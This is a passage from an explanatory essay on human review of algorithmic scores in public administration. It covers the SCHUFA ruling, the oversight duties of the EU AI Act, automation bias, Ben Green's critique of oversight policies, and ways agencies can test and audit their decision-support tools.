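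The word "solely" seemed to let agencies and companies avoid the rule easily, by adding a person who signed whatever the software produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the number and that the bank had made the decision.

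The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

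The ruling concerned a private company and a loan, but its reasoning could also apply to a public agency that buys scores and nearly always acts on them. It applies less clearly when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, as the Dutch tax authorities did, because that agency can't say that another organisation holds the explanation. It is also uncertain whether choosing a file for review counts as a decision. A parent whose payment stops during the review has a stronger argument that it does than one who never notices the check. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, so it doesn't settle anything about IPIC.

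Courts will also have to decide how to tell whether an agency draws strongly on a score. They could look at how rarely staff depart from it. Polish job-centre staff, for example, changed fewer than one in a hundred of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people. However, this measure could overestimate a score's influence, because staff might have made many of the same decisions without it, as they probably would have in Allegheny.

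The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further and says what the human must be able to do. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to decide on public benefits, asylum claims and police matters. Article 14 is mainly a duty on developers. They must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
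- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the systems and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

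These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and asylum. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

The evidence on automation bias gives little reason to expect that awareness alone will help much. Warning Skitka's students about both kinds of error didn't reduce their errors of omission. Article 14's warning also covers only relying on a system too much, though the Los Angeles caseworkers rejected many correct answers as well. Article 26's requirement that reviewers have authority and support is more promising because it concerns the organisation as well as the reviewer's state of mind. But an agency could dispute whether "support" includes enough time to read the file.

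The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have defined, so Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act. A tool like IPIC might too, if an EU country used one. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion and covers simple arithmetic as well as machine learning.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, one of the two researchers who ran the experiments on risk scores and race, examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He argues that such policies wrongly assume people can reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong, correct it, and leave it alone when it is right.

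His second argument, which follows from the first, is that the policy gives a false sense of security if the oversight doesn't work. An agency can adopt a flawed tool more easily because a person will be checking it, and can avoid responsibility more easily afterwards because a person made the decision. The Home Office told the person who had requested the IPIC documents that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker", and Dutch officials made the same point about the benefits model. Even if both statements are true, a parent or a migrant can't learn from them whether the caseworker had a real chance of spotting a mistake.

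Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

The experiments in this field give him considerable support. Neither Green and Chen's volunteers nor the European recruiters and bankers reliably corrected their tools. This isn't surprising, though, because they couldn't meet the person, ring a doctor or ask a colleague, and so had little information to correct the tools with.

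Officials sometimes do better when they have information besides the score. When a technical fault lowered some of the scores in Allegheny, staff who could read the original records still investigated many of those families. In the Colorado trial, teams knew the allegation, which the tool didn't use, and they seem to have protected children better with the score than without it. In both places staff had some time to look into a case and the authority to disagree with the tool. The best reply to Green is therefore that human review can work under these conditions, but many of the policies he criticises don't ensure them.

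However, neither example shows that staff noticed a faulty score. The Allegheny staff may simply have ignored it, and the Colorado trial didn't test for faults. Reviewers also couldn't detect a disparity across thousands of families from information about one, however detailed. The reply leaves Green's proposal largely intact, because it is fair to ask an agency that claims to have given its reviewers information, time and authority to prove it.

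Even where routine checking achieves little, a right to human review is also worth keeping because a complaint can add new information. When Ruby contests her debt, she brings a fact that the software lacked, so the official who hears her complaint can judge the case much better than one who only looks again at the same screen. That protects only people who know that they can complain and what they are accused of, and many Dutch parents didn't know what they had supposedly done wrong.

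### Safeguards an agency can test

The simplest change is to ask for the same explanation whether an official accepts or rejects a recommendation. In the example of the caseworker, adding four minutes to acceptances as well as rejections brings her threshold back from 70% to 50%. However, the extra time is a problem for an agency with a backlog, and she may soon paste the same sentence into every box. To test the change, an agency could randomly assign teams to explain only rejections, both decisions, or neither, then have experienced staff who hadn't seen the recommendations judge a sample of the cases. The change would be worthwhile if teams that explained both rejected more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting many more of the right ones.

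Agencies should also audit the advice that staff accept. If staff accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations and 10% of those are wrong, they have accepted 95 mistakes. A supervisor who reads only the explanations for the 50 rejections will see none of them. If she checks a random sample of 100 accepted cases, she should find about ten mistakes and could estimate that the true rate is between 5% and 18%. The auditor needs to judge each case before seeing what the tool recommended, or she may defer to it as the staff did.

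The Home Office told the requester that it checks IPIC each year by taking a random sample of data from a feature or rule. As described, this check could reveal a faulty rule or an outdated record, but not whether caseworkers accept recommendations they should reject.

For a tool that selects people for investigation, an agency can mix randomly chosen files into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers find a serious mistake in 12% of the files the tool picked and 11% of the random ones, the tool adds very little, and the people it picked have waited for their money for little reason. To find out whether the flag itself affects reviewers, the agency could give them copies of closed files and tell a random half of the reviewers that the model had rated each file high-risk. If that half recommended stopping more benefits, the label would be the cause. Closed files are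 better because no one would lose money as a result of the experiment.

Somebody also has to compare the people selected with everyone who could have been selected. The Dutch government published figures on partners and social-assistance income only after it had stopped using the model. An agency could produce the same figures every month. A difference between groups wouldn't prove discrimination, because real error rates may differ between them, but the random files would help check whether they do.

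Agencies could give both reviewers and claimants the reason for a flag. If Pieter knew that a change in childcare hours had raised the score, he could ask for the contract and close the file when it arrived. This might not work, since lists of reasons did little to improve counsellors' accuracy in the employment experiment. But the parent could also use the reason, and she may be the only person who knows what happened. An agency could test this by telling half of the selected parents exactly which entry it doubted, then checking whether it settled their cases faster and reversed fewer decisions on appeal than for the other half.

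Before the audit, the agency should decide what error rate would make it suspend the tool and who has the power to suspend it. Neither Pieter nor a caseworker who rejects one recommendation at a time can stop a faulty model from sending the next file.
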